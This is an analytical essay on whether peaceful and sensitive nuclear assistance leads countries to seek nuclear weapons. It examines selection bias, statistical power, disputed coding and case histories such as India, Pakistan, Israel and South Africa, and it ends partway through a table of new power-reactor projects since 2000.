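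Suppliers' preferences for allies, enemies of their enemies, and democracies bias the comparison between recipients and non-recipients in different directions. A country allied to a great power has less need of its own bomb, so favouring allies makes recipients look safer. Favouring countries that share an enemy with the supplier makes recipients look more dangerous, because having an enemy is a reason to want a bomb. The effect of favouring democracies is unclear. Public data on alliances and rivalries also don't show what a supplier privately knew about a recipient.

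In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that a supplier's strategic position best explains sensitive nuclear transfers and that economic motives don't explain them. In a talk at the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Kroenig (2010) argued that a new nuclear state causes the most trouble for countries strong enough to invade it. Those countries can no longer attack or threaten it as easily, they may be drawn into its crises, and their offers of military protection become less valuable to others. A country too weak to invade avoids these losses, and may benefit if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

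Kroenig therefore expects sensitive help when the supplier is weak relative to the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when the supplier doesn't depend on a superpower for its security. France's help to Israel illustrates the last two conditions. Both countries were hostile to Nasser's Egypt, which supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria, and France was independent enough to ignore American objections.

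A supplier that wants to constrain an enemy gains little from helping a country that never gets near a bomb, so it has good reason to pick a government that is determined and likely to succeed. If suppliers did this, some of the success that Kroenig attributes to sensitive help reflects their choice of recipients who were likely to succeed anyway. Controlling for rivalry removes only part of this bias, because two countries with equally long rivalries may differ greatly in their determination to get a bomb.

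Commercial motives would confound the result less, since a firm's wish for an export contract has no obvious connection with the buyer's security. A study of bilateral agreements, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative at George Washington University, found that economic competition shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic goals did, and that some deals had little or no strategic motive. It also found that principled restraint dampened competition between some pairs of countries. These findings need not contradict Kroenig's, because selling a power station is a different decision from handing over a reprocessing plant.

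### What competition does to caution

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the terms of supply depend on how many sellers there are and whether the great powers can restrain them. A buyer with several possible suppliers can make them compete. Sellers respond with lower prices, bigger reactors and looser conditions on military use, and a strict supplier risks losing the contract.

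The great powers want to stop this kind of bidding, but they must cooperate to do it. Gheorghe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to each other to cooperate until the mid-1970s. From 1975 they worked together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and tightened the terms for reactor sales. After 1991 the United States had no equal and could strengthen the group further.

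If Gheorghe is right, the selection effect probably changed direction. In the early decades, a government privately interested in weapons could usually find a supplier, which tends to create a false link between help and proliferation. Later suppliers were warier, which tends to hide a real link. An estimate for 1950 to 2000 mixes the two periods, so these errors may partly cancel.

Gheorghe's theory also covers only what governments do once they have decided to seek nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to build them quickly. Gheorghe explicitly denies that buying nuclear technology automatically creates an interest in a bomb. In this account, buyers often come to the market because they already want weapons, which would inflate Fuhrmann's estimate.

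### Which came first

The simplest way to check whether a country's interest in a bomb led to the help is to compare dates. If the help came before the country showed any interest, the interest can't have led to it.

Governments that received sensitive nuclear help often wanted a bomb before the help arrived. China decided to build one in 1955, three years before the first Soviet help on Kroenig's list, and Pakistan did so in 1972, two years before its first French help. By the Way and Weeks dates, Libya had been pursuing weapons for 27 years when it first received sensitive help, and Egypt had given up six years before it received any help of this kind. Iraq and Iran began their pursuit after their first sensitive help, but on Jo and Gartzke's list both already had weapons programmes when that help arrived. Sensitive help therefore seems to have done little to make governments want a bomb.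 It could still have helped them finish one, which is Kroenig's main claim.

Governments that sought nuclear weapons had usually signed ordinary cooperation agreements first. Pakistan signed one with the United States in 1955, long before it decided to build a bomb. This order fits Fuhrmann's theory, but signing was so common that almost any government that later sought weapons would have had an agreement by then, whether or not the agreement made any difference.

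Comparing dates also assumes that a government's motive begins when it starts pursuing nuclear weapons, but it may have wanted to keep the option open for years before that. Sweden planned its energy programme partly as a source of plutonium, yet on the Way and Weeks list it never went beyond exploring nuclear weapons. An old rivalry, like that between India and Pakistan, could also have caused both the agreement and the weapons programme, whichever came first.

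### Delayed measures of help

Many researchers account for the order of events in a regression by using lagged variables, which predict this year's decisions from an earlier year's help. Miller did this with reactors. With a lag, a programme that starts in 1975 cannot explain an agreement signed in 1974, unless the government was already planning the programme when it signed.

That exception is important because nuclear projects are slow. Suppose a government becomes interested in a bomb in 1960, signs a research agreement in 1962 and starts a weapons programme in 1968. A regression with a one-year or five-year lag will count the agreement as help that came before the programme. Only a lag of more than six years would exclude the agreement, and it would also miss any effect that help had within those six years.

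Lagging makes even less difference when the researcher measures help by a running total of agreements. The total for 1974 is usually close to the total for 1975, so the lagged regression is almost the same as the original one.

### Two equations at once

Fuhrmann also used models that treat help and weapons pursuit as affecting each other, and still concluded that peaceful help leads to proliferation. In simplified form, such a model has two equations:

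help = a + b × pursuit + other causes of help

pursuit = c + d × help + other causes of pursuit

The effect of interest is d, the effect of nuclear help on the pursuit of weapons. The estimate b allows for the possibility that governments seek help because they want weapons, or that suppliers refuse to help governments that want them.

Infinitely many combinations of b and d can fit the same correlation, so the two equations alone can't separate the two effects. To separate them, the researcher needs at least one instrument, which is what economists call a factor that changes how much help a country receives but has no other connection with its interest in a bomb. If countries that get more help because of the instrument later seek weapons more often, the researcher can attribute the difference to the help.

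Fuhrmann found that alliances, shared enemies and democracy all predict who gets help, but it is hard to find an instrument among them because each could also affect whether a government wants a bomb. An alliance may make a bomb unnecessary, while a shared enemy may make one attractive. If the pursuit equation omits such a factor, the estimated effect of help will include some of the factor's own effect. Researchers can't confirm from the data that an instrument is valid, because they would need to know the unmeasured motives.

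Competition between exporters is a more promising candidate. A country might receive a generous offer because two foreign manufacturers had no orders that year, which has little to do with the country's rivalries. But sellers compete hardest for large industrialising countries, which are also more likely to seek a bomb, so a researcher would have to use changes in the sellers' circumstances rather than the number of sellers interested in a particular buyer.

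### Matching, and how strong a hidden motive must be

Matching, which Kroenig used for sensitive transfers and Fuhrmann and Lupu used for the NPT, makes the compared cases more alike on the factors the researcher has measured. It also relies little on the exact form of a regression equation. But it assumes that no other important difference remains between the matched cases. This assumption is especially doubtful here because, as CSIS points out, a government that wants nuclear weapons has a reason to hide the evidence.

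A researcher can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole difference in risk between recipients and other countries. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published a rule for this in 1959, during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. If help has no effect and one hidden yes-or-no factor produces the whole risk ratio, that factor must be more common among recipients by at least that ratio, and must multiply the risk by at least as much. In the invented example where help does nothing, recipients' risk was 2.5 times that of other countries. A private interest in a bomb was 4.5 times as common among recipients and multiplied the risk by ten, so it met both conditions.

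Kroenig's adjusted ratio for sensitive help is 8.1. Wanting a bomb must raise the chance of getting one by a larger factor, because no government builds one without trying. Pursuit was also about 17 times as common among recipients. By Way's dates, ten of Kroenig's twelve recipients pursued weapons at some time (all except Japan and Algeria), compared with seven of the other 144 or so countries after 1954. The difference would be smaller among countries with similar industries and rivalries, and some recipients may have begun their pursuit because of the help. Even so, motive is a serious rival explanation for the main result.

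Motive is a weaker rival explanation in Kroenig's comparison of states that already had weapons programmes, where the ratio is 4.4. To explain this ratio, the hidden factor would have to be something like exceptional determination, and if half the recipients had it, no more than about one in nine of the other states could. A difference that large seems unlikely. But the interval around 4.4 begins at 1.1, and a small difference in determination would be enough to explain a ratio that low.

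### Leaving out what help changes

Another remedy is to leave post-treatment variables out of the model, as Miller did in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. This does not control for motives that existed before the help.

Leaving out a variable that nuclear help may have affected can also worsen selection bias, because the same variable may reflect a government's earlier intentions. For example, without NPT membership in the model, it is harder to distinguish governments that never wanted a bomb from more ambitious ones.

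Researchers can often do better by measuring such factors before the first help arrives. A country's industry in 1954 can show whether the country was already able to attempt a bomb, and it can't be a result of a reactor bought in 1960. This is harder for NPT membership, since the treaty didn't exist when many countries first received help. Measuring early also misses anything that changed between 1954 and the purchase, such as a new rivalry.

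### When supply changes for outside reasons

A stronger design would look for help that started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the recipient. For example, a supplier might leave the export business because of an election or a bankruptcy at home, and its customers would lose help whatever their private plans. A researcher could identify each country's main supplier before the withdrawal, then compare the later weapons efforts of countries that had relied on this supplier with those of countries that had relied on others. The comparison should include all the former customers, even those that found a new supplier, because finding one may itself be a sign of determination.

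Many famous cut-offs of nuclear help can't be used to separate the effect of the help from the effect of the motive. Between 1976 and 1978, France dropped plans to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and then Pakistan after the United States objected that the two countries might use the plants for weapons. Suspicion about the buyers caused these cancellations, so they have the selection problem too.

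When the Soviet Union collapsed, its customers lost nuclear help for reasons unrelated to their own nuclear plans. Cuba, for instance, had to stop work on two Soviet-designed power reactors in 1992. But these countries also lost trade, money and in some cases military protection. If one of them had then sought a bomb, a researcher couldn't tell whether losing its reactors or losing its protector had mattered. To isolate the effect of nuclear help, a researcher needs an event that changes the help without otherwise changing the country's security.

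Gheorghe's study comes closer to this design than the standard regressions because it relates proliferation to market-wide changes that few individual buyers could control. The data cover 1939 to 2014 and identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave its weapons up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply once suppliers began to coordinate.

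The timing fits the theory, but the evidence comes from comparing three periods, and much else changed between them. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, argues that a strengthening system of treaties and rules explains the trends more simply. That system began with the NPT and grew to include regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and, from 2004, a United Nations requirement that every country control sensitive exports. Early also suggests that suppliers were generous in the 1950s because they underestimated the danger, then learned from India's 1974 test and became more cautious. Reduced supply could have slowed proliferation under either explanation, but under the first, treaties and norms also contributed by making governments less willing to seek weapons.

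The counts also look less impressive without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had the bomb before a free nuclear market emerged. That leaves seven acquisitions: four between 1953 and 1974, two in the next period and one in the last. If those seven had occurred at random over the 62 years, there would be about a one-in-five chance of four or more falling in the first 22 years.

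In *Market of Doom*, a book on the same theory, Gheorghe contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited the early competition among suppliers, with Brazil and Iraq, which met a united front. But Kroenig's table lists both Brazil and Iraq as receiving sensitive help after 1975, or just before the front could have had much effect, so the suppliers were not fully united. Early proposes a better test for the coming decades. Gheorghe expects competition to return as power spreads among more countries. If sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants then rise sharply and more states seek weapons, the market theory will have predicted something that the theory of learning suppliers did not.

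Even a perfect cut-off would leave a researcher with too few cases. Suppose help doubles the ten-year risk of starting a weapons programme, from 3.5 to 7 percent. Suppose also that a supplier's withdrawal reduces the share of its former customers receiving help by only 30 percentage points, because many find another supplier and others never received help worth losing. Their average risk would then fall by about one percentage point, or about half a weapons programme fewer among 50 former customers over ten years. An effect on something more common, such as the building of small enrichment or reprocessing laboratories, would be easier to detect, but the researcher would still have to show that such laboratories lead to bombs.

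## Few cases, disputed coding and the limits of the measurements

Even if recipients of nuclear help were just like other countries, the results would depend on having enough weapons programmes to compare and on recording both the help and the programmes correctly. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed the new statistical work in the same journal issue as Kroenig's article on sensitive transfers. They complained that the dates on which weapons programmes begin and end are ambiguous, but that researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. They also thought that researchers often chose datasets for convenience, used poor stand-ins for things that are hard to measure, and left out prestige and the influence of nuclear bureaucracies altogether.

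Montgomery and Sagan used the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of ready-made datasets. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and estimates for Kargil fall on both sides of that line. A claim that nuclear-armed states don't fight wars with each other can therefore depend on one disputed death toll. Studies of nuclear assistance are just as sensitive to single cases.

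### What one agreement counts for

A count of agreements gives equal weight to very different kinds of assistance. In Keeley's list, entry 1127 is a 1985 agreement between China and Indonesia that appears to cover training, while entry 1128 is China's agreement, reported in 1990, to supply Iran with a small research reactor. Each adds one to the recipient's total. Sorting agreements by type would separate these two, but it would still count a course for five technicians the same as one for five hundred.

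The newest version of the list also includes joint statements, minutes of meetings and communiqués. Keeley notes that some of these only acknowledge that two countries cooperate. The longer list is a fuller record of diplomacy, but counting its entries may give a worse measure of how much help countries provided. The date of a formal agreement can also be uncertain. Keeley's sources give dates fourteen months apart for when one German agreement on radiation protection took effect.

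Many agreements also led to nothing, like those of the twenty-four countries that signed a power agreement and never started a reactor. Suppose that real help doubles the risk of a weapons programme, but 40 percent of countries with an agreement received nothing under it. Their average risk is then only 1.6 times the normal one:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Suppose also that 10 percent of countries without a listed agreement received help anyway, through a commercial contract. The average risk among all countries without a listed agreement is then 1.1 times the normal one, so the measured ratio falls to 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.5. The researcher finds about half of the real increase and would need far more data to distinguish it from chance.

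This calculation assumes that agreements lapsed equally often among governments with and without an interest in a bomb. If interested governments pushed harder to get the help they had been promised, they may have received more of it than governments that let their agreements lapse, but a count of agreements would not show the difference.

### Dating a secret decision

Mistakes about weapons programmes matter more because there are so few programmes. A coder has to decide in which year a government moved from considering a bomb to trying to build one, usually from declassified papers, interviews and known purchases. The dataset records a single year, whether the coder has a signed order or is guessing. *The Analyst's Dilemma*, which draws on experience coding such a dataset, reports that it was hard to reach consensus even on a narrow historical point and describes the result as "artificial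 certainty".

As CSIS warns, small changes in how researchers interpret the history can change their findings. In Miller's comparison of yearly rates, for example, four of the fifteen weapons programme starts occurred in countries with an energy programme, and two of those four are disputed. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date Iran's first weapons programme from 1974, a year before Iran began building its power reactor, so by their dating Iran started without an energy programme. The table shows how recoding these two cases changes the comparison, counting only Iran's first start and leaving the number of country-years unchanged.

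| Coding | Starts with an energy programme | Starts without one | Ratio of yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's main coding | 4 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Argentina never sought a bomb | 3 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Iran started in 1974 | 3 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Both changes | 2 | 12 | 1.2 |

Two defensible coding decisions remove most of the apparent danger. Among countries with reactors already operating, only Argentina started a weapons programme, so the group's rate would be zero without it. Other decisions would raise the ratio, such as counting Australia and Iraq as having energy programmes, as WISE proposes.

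Even the date a country acquired a nuclear weapon is sometimes disputed. By Kroenig's definition, India acquired one when it exploded a device in 1974. Bleek dates the acquisition to 1987, when India had a weapon it could deliver. For Pakistan, Kroenig's date is 1990 and Bleek's is 1987. Montgomery and Sagan recommend repeating the analysis with other codings, and several authors, including Kroenig and Miller, have done so, but they usually replace one full set of codings with another. If seven countries each have two plausible codings, these can be combined into 2^7, or 128, datasets. A researcher could run the model on all of them and report the full range of results.

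Testing a model against existing datasets doesn't solve the problem either. PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a model of proliferation from its own experts' judgements and validated it this way. A good match shows that the laboratory's experts and the academic coders see history similarly, but they may have read the same books and share the same mistakes.

### Transfers that nobody recorded

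Suppliers of sensitive nuclear technology have good reasons to hide their help. According to Kroenig's table, Pakistan began helping Libya in 1997, but this became public only after Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. A researcher compiling the same table in 2002 would have listed Libya as having received no help.

Kroenig's two-source rule is a sensible guard against rumour, but it means that a transfer with fewer than two sources is coded as no help. The resulting error could overstate or understate the link between sensitive help and building a bomb. Historians have studied the successful bomb programmes most closely, so they are more likely to have found the foreign help behind them. If four other governments secretly received sensitive help and never built a bomb, three of sixteen recipients would have succeeded, rather than three of twelve. But if one of the six countries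 thought to have built a bomb without such help had in fact received some, the figure would be four of thirteen.

### How large an effect the data could show

Statisticians call the chance that a test will detect a real effect its power. Miller's data are suitable for working it out. They contain 780 country-years with a reactor operating or under construction, and governments without one started weapons programmes at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. If reactors make no difference, the expected number of starts in those 780 country-years is:

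780 × 0.002 = 1.56

The actual number will vary by chance. When events are rare and independent, the probability of exactly k of them, with m expected, follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With m = 1.56, chance alone produces four or more starts about 7 percent of the time and five or more about 2 percent. A result is therefore significant at the usual 5 percent level only if there are at least five starts. The next table gives the probability of five or more starts, depending on how dangerous reactors are.

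| True effect of an energy programme | Expected starts | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2% |
| Doubles the risk | 3.1 | 21% |
| Triples it | 4.7 | 50% |
| Quadruples it | 6.2 | 75% |
| Multiplies it by five | 7.8 | 89% |

If reactors doubled the risk, a study like Miller's would miss it about four times out of five. We should therefore expect these data to show no significant effect whether reactors are harmless or moderately dangerous. As Miller argues, a fivefold or larger increase would probably have shown up. The data also can't establish that reactors lower the risk. Even no starts in 780 country-years would not be a significant result, because that would happen by chance about 21 percent of the time if reactors had no effect.

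The calculation overstates the statistical power. It treats the rate of 0.2 percent as known exactly, although it comes from only eleven starts. Allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, with fourteen starts in total, lowers the power to detect a doubling to a little under 19 percent. The calculation also assumes that every country-year carries the same risk, that one government's decision doesn't affect another's and that the data contain no coding errors. It ignores confounders, and adjusting for them in a regression usually lowers the power, because countries with reactors differ so much from the rest in wealth and industry.

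Agreements are more common than reactors, but having more country-years with agreements doesn't make up for the small number of weapons programme starts. Suppose that half of all country-years had an agreement, that agreements doubled the risk of a start, and that there were fifteen starts in all. We would expect ten of the starts to be in countries with agreements, but a test would need at least twelve to detect the effect, which would happen only about 21 percent of the time. Fuhrmann's test may have had more power because it used the number of agreements, which carries more information than a yes or no, but it drew on the same short list of weapons programmes.

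Low power also makes significant results less reliable. In the reactor example, five starts are about 3.2 times the number expected by chance, so a study that detected a true doubling of the risk would report that reactors had at least tripled it. Journals and readers pay more attention to significant findings, so the published estimates in a field like this are likely to be too large on average. Kroenig's hazard ratio of 8.1 may well be an overestimate for this reason alone, even if sensitive help does let states get a bomb sooner.

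Waiting for more data won't help much. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the rate at which weapons programmes start, a researcher would need around nine expected starts, or 4,500 country-years with reactors, nearly six times Miller's number. About twenty-four countries without nuclear weapons were running power reactors in 2017. If the sample grew by that many country-years annually from the end of Miller's data in 2000, it would be large enough in about 2155, or sooner if governments started weapons programmes more often.

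### More explanations than events

Researchers add controls to deal with confounders, but each control uses up some of the limited information in the data. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten events per variable, though some statisticians accept five. Kroenig's fullest model has at least eight variables and at most nine acquisitions, or about one event per variable. Fifteen cases of states starting to pursue nuclear weapons would support one or two variables under the ten-event rule, or three under the five-event rule. That is too few to adjust for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, even before including nuclear help.

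A model with too many variables can overfit, which means that it fits chance features of its cases along with any real pattern. Some combination of trade, income and alliances will pick out the nine countries that had built a bomb by 2000, and the fit will look impressive even if that combination is no use for predicting which country will build one next.

Trying many models can also produce false positives. A researcher with three lists of weapons programmes, three measures of help, three sets of controls and two time periods can run 54 versions of the same test. If help has no effect, two or three of them will still be significant at the 5 percent level on average. A researcher may report one of these in good faith, having tried several reasonable models and found the one with a clear result more convincing. It therefore helps that Miller reported all twenty-four extra models. Only one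 showed a significantly higher risk of pursuit, which is about what chance would produce.

The same applies to a whole field. If researchers tested thirty-one variables once each, and none were related to proliferation or to each other, they would have an 80 percent chance of at least one statistically significant finding.

### Bell's test of thirty-one predictors

Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables from the quantitative literature. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), Solingen and Malnight call the results damning because no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

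Bell used extreme bounds analysis to test whether a variable's apparent effect survives changes in the rest of the model. The researcher reruns the model with different sets of controls and records how often the effect keeps its sign and stays statistically significant. Choosing three controls from thirty other variables gives 4,060 versions of the model.

Another method, cross-validation, tests for overfitting directly by estimating the model on some of the cases and using it to predict the others. Bell found that predictions for the cases left out were poor, and hardly better than those of an extremely simple model. Bell also used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the cases into groups, for instance by whether a country has a rival and then by whether it is rich. This can pick up combinations that an ordinary regression would miss, such as help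 that is dangerous only in a crisis, but it didn't show any of the variables to be a strong predictor either.

Solingen and Malnight report one verdict for all the variables together, so we can't tell whether measures of nuclear help did better or worse than the others. These measures could also fail Bell's first test even if help matters, because many of the thousands of models will include a measure of technical capacity, a post-treatment variable. Bell accepts the general point that models often neglect indirect effects, and that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect.

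In their reply, Solingen and Malnight agree with most of Bell's criticisms but think that experts already knew about them. They also object that poor measures may have made some good explanations look bad. In Solingen's theory, governments whose supporters gain from the world economy tend to give up nuclear weapons. Statistical studies usually measure this by the ratio of trade to national income. South Korea's President Park chose an outward-looking economic policy in 1964, when the country's trade ratio was still very low, so for several years the data would have made his government look inward-looking. A count of agreements may be just as poor a measure of nuclear know-how.

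They recommend comparing cases closely and using Bayesian models for the statistics. In these models, the researcher first states how plausible different effects are, then updates that judgement with the data. This makes the uncertainty explicit. But with four starts among countries with reactors, the data will change the initial judgement only a little, so a researcher who began by thinking reactors were dangerous will probably still think so.

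Jeffrey Kaplow and Erik Gartzke, who each co-wrote one of the earlier studies, also used methods designed for prediction and got more encouraging results. They found that having a nuclear-armed rival was the strongest predictor of moving from latency to a weapon. That finding is about motive and doesn't support any measure of nuclear help.

### Newer models and measures

*Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling* (2023) seems to overturn Bell's conclusion about prediction. It reports that a neural network using 41 variables classified country-years as no interest, exploration, pursuit or acquisition with more than 90 percent accuracy. The data covered 119 countries and 4,587 country-years up to 2000.

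The way the data were divided makes this result much less impressive. The paper assigned country-years at random, 60 percent to train the network and the rest to choose and test the final version. The network could therefore train on Iran in 1987 and 1989 and then be tested on Iran in 1988, when almost nothing had changed. Predicting that each country would keep its status from the year before would also do very well. If countries had changed status 100 times in these data, that rule would be right about 98 percent of the time. A useful warning system has to predict the changes, preferably for countries or years it has never seen.

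The paper acknowledges that a high accuracy score can be misleading because weapons programmes are rare, and it checks each category separately. The network had trouble telling countries that were exploring a bomb from those with no interest in one. The paper explains that a country developing civil nuclear power can look much like one in the early stages of a weapons effort. A coder looking at the same evidence could make the same mistake, which is a problem for any study of civil nuclear help.

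*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) uses a more demanding test. It fits models to data from one period, tests them on other periods, and then shifts the time window. It finds that the factors associated with proliferation have changed over the nuclear age, which is a further reason to distrust a single estimate for the whole period. But dividing the fifteen starts evenly between two periods would leave seven or eight in each, so any estimate of how the effect of nuclear help has changed will be extremely rough.

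Researchers can also get more information by replacing the rare outcome with one that varies across all countries. Bradley Smith and William Spaniel's index, ν-CLEAR, estimates each country's proficiency in nuclear technology. Jo and Gartzke's scale gives making nitric acid the same weight as having nuclear engineers. Smith and Spaniel instead treat proficiency as a hidden quantity and infer it from what each country can do. A capability that only advanced countries have raises the estimate more than one that nearly every country has. The method also gives a margin of error for each score.

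With such an index, a researcher could ask whether countries that received help became more proficient than similar countries that didn't. Every country has a score every year, so the answer wouldn't depend on fifteen starts. But if running a reactor counts toward the score, a country that imports one would become more proficient by definition. The index also can't show what a government will do with its skills. Japan and Germany are highly proficient but haven't built a bomb, and a researcher would have to study their individual decisions to learn why.

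## Case histories as a check on the statistics, including deals since 2000

A dataset can record that a country received foreign help and later built a bomb. Case histories are needed to learn whether the government already wanted the bomb when the help arrived, whether its weapons scientists used the help, and whether they could have managed without it. South Africa, India, Pakistan and Israel all received help and built weapons, but the answers differ a good deal among them.

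### Four bombs and the help behind them

South Africa signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957. Dozens of its scientists trained in America, and in 1965 it started up a research reactor supplied by the United States. All this came before its weapons programme, even by Jo and Gartzke's early date of 1971. But South Africa enriched the uranium for its bombs in a plant using a process it had developed itself, so the reactor gave the programme little except experience. The training probably mattered more. The head of the country's Atomic Energy Board publicly credited it with much of South Africa's nuclear progress, which supports Fuhrmann's claim that even teaching scientists carries some risk. Still, South Africa had uranium mines and a strong chemical industry, and it could probably have built a bomb without American training, though more slowly.

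India used civil nuclear help much more directly. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. An American engineering firm later drew up plans for the plant that reprocessed the reactor's fuel. The device India exploded in 1974 contained plutonium from this reactor. Indian leaders began to debate a bomb seriously only after China's test in 1964, although Homi Bhabha, who ran the nuclear programme, had wanted the option of a bomb from the start. India could probably have produced the plutonium alone eventually, since its engineers later built a larger reactor at the same site. But that reactor didn't start up until 1985, so the Canadian one may have saved India about a decade.

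Pakistan got an American research reactor and a Canadian power reactor, but used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bombs. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp 2008) traces that technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The ordinary civil help came before Pakistan decided to build a bomb and contributed mainly trained people. Pakistan got the centrifuge designs and the Chinese weapon design after that decision, and would have found them much harder to replace than the civil help.

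Israel's leaders wanted at least the option of a bomb before France agreed to build the reactor at Dimona, and France knew the reactor could help make one. Israel's history is therefore good evidence that sensitive help makes it easier for a government that wants weapons to get them, but it is almost no evidence of what happens when a supplier sells peaceful technology to a government with no interest in weapons.

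India best fits Fuhrmann's argument, and Israel and Pakistan best fit Kroenig's. None of the four countries made the material for its first bomb in a power reactor, as one would expect from Miller's results. But because all four succeeded, these cases can't show how often countries receive help without building a bomb.

### Can help slow a programme down?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, studied failures as well as successes in the book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), who discuss the book with Hymans in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, summarise its evidence on how long weapons programmes take:

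| Programmes that began | Attempts | Successes | Average time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | 17 years |

If success had been equally likely in both periods, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. The three later successes were South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and Iran had not finished.

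Hymans blames bad management. Scientists work well when leaders give them resources, let them control their own work and appeal to their national pride. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where leaders govern through personal power rather than settled rules, they tend to interfere and the work suffers. Most countries that have tried to build a bomb since 1970 had governments closer to this type.

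Hymans argues that foreign help can further weaken a struggling nuclear program by giving frustrated scientists a chance to leave. Yugoslavia's scientists used their Atoms for Peace contacts to find jobs in the West. When President Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, too few of them were left to build one. In Argentina, the problem was a scientist from abroad. President Perón gave the Austrian-born physicist Ronald Richter a laboratory on an island, and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, which was false.

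Alexander Montgomery's chapter "Stop Helping Me" (2013), in a book that Fuhrmann co-edited, tested the argument on many countries. It measured neo-patrimonial rule with parts of Polity IV, a dataset on countries' political institutions. According to Hymans, its statistical results support the view that help can impede a programme, rather than Fuhrmann's view that help promotes one.

Fuhrmann was not persuaded by Hymans's argument. Ten neo-patrimonial states had pursued weapons by Hymans's own data, but Fuhrmann could think of no case besides Yugoslavia where civil help had driven scientists away and delayed the bomb. He thought Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have made more progress with more trained people. He also objected that the argument awkwardly implies suppliers should have been eager to help Syria's nuclear programme.

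Hymans replied that this was a caricature. The book argues that badly run programmes benefit much less from help than well-run ones and may sometimes end up worse off, not that help always harms them. The two also disagree about India, which clearly benefited from help. Fuhrmann points out that India and Yugoslavia score about the same on the book's index of government capacity. Hymans calls that index crude and says that India in the 1960s and 1970s had unusually strong institutions for a developing country. He may well be right, but knowing that India got the bomb and Yugoslavia didn't makes it easier to see strong institutions in India.

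Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, doubts that interference explains even Iraq's failure. Saddam Hussein largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they made little progress. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under the same government. In China, Mao interfered more than Saddam did, but the bomb project still succeeded. Hymans attributes this partly to a general, Nie Rongzhen, who shielded the scientists.

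The evidence on programme length can't show by itself that help slows programmes. The NPT and tighter export controls, both new in the 1970s, would have lengthened later programmes regardless of who managed them. Countries with weak industry also need more help and take longer, so help would be correlated with slow programmes even if it sped up every one of them.

The milder version of Hymans's claim is more plausible. If sensitive help works mainly in well-run programmes, Kroenig's hazard ratio, which is based on China, Israel and Pakistan, describes recipients that could use the help. It would overstate the danger of giving the same help to a state like Libya and understate it for a country like South Korea. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, notes that under Hymans's theory, advanced American allies would be the countries most likely to build a bomb quickly if they decided to.

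### Centrifuges without a supplier

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could match.

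In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technical barrier to building centrifuges gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering tools became good enough for the job. Kemp and Hymans agree that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme. That difficulty held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

Kemp's finding suggests that a poor country's programme, which probably could not have managed without help in 1960, may often be able to today. If so, the effect that Kroenig estimated from transfers beginning between 1958 and 1974 would be smaller now. A government that wants to avoid attention would also have another reason to skip power reactors, which Miller argues make a weapons programme easier to detect.

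However, building a few working centrifuges is much easier than running the thousands of simple machines needed for a steady supply of bomb material. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all obtained foreign designs, which suggests that they expected to save time or avoid mistakes. Even the United States learned from someone who had already built centrifuges. According to Wood and colleagues, American intelligence agents met the engineer Gernot Zippe in 1956, after his release from the Soviet Union, and he later repeated his Soviet centrifuge work at the University of Virginia.

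Many countries have also built centrifuges without going on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp gives Italy and Sweden as examples, and thinks most such states valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on the motives for seeking weapons, since controls on technology will become less effective.

### New power reactors since 2000

Kroenig's data end in 2000, as do Fuhrmann's and most of Miller's. What has happened since is therefore a fresh test, because none of them could have fitted a model to it. Five countries have begun building their first power reactors in that time:

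| Country | Construction began | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2012 | South Korea |
| Belarus | 2013 | Russia |
| Bangladesh | 2017 | Russia |
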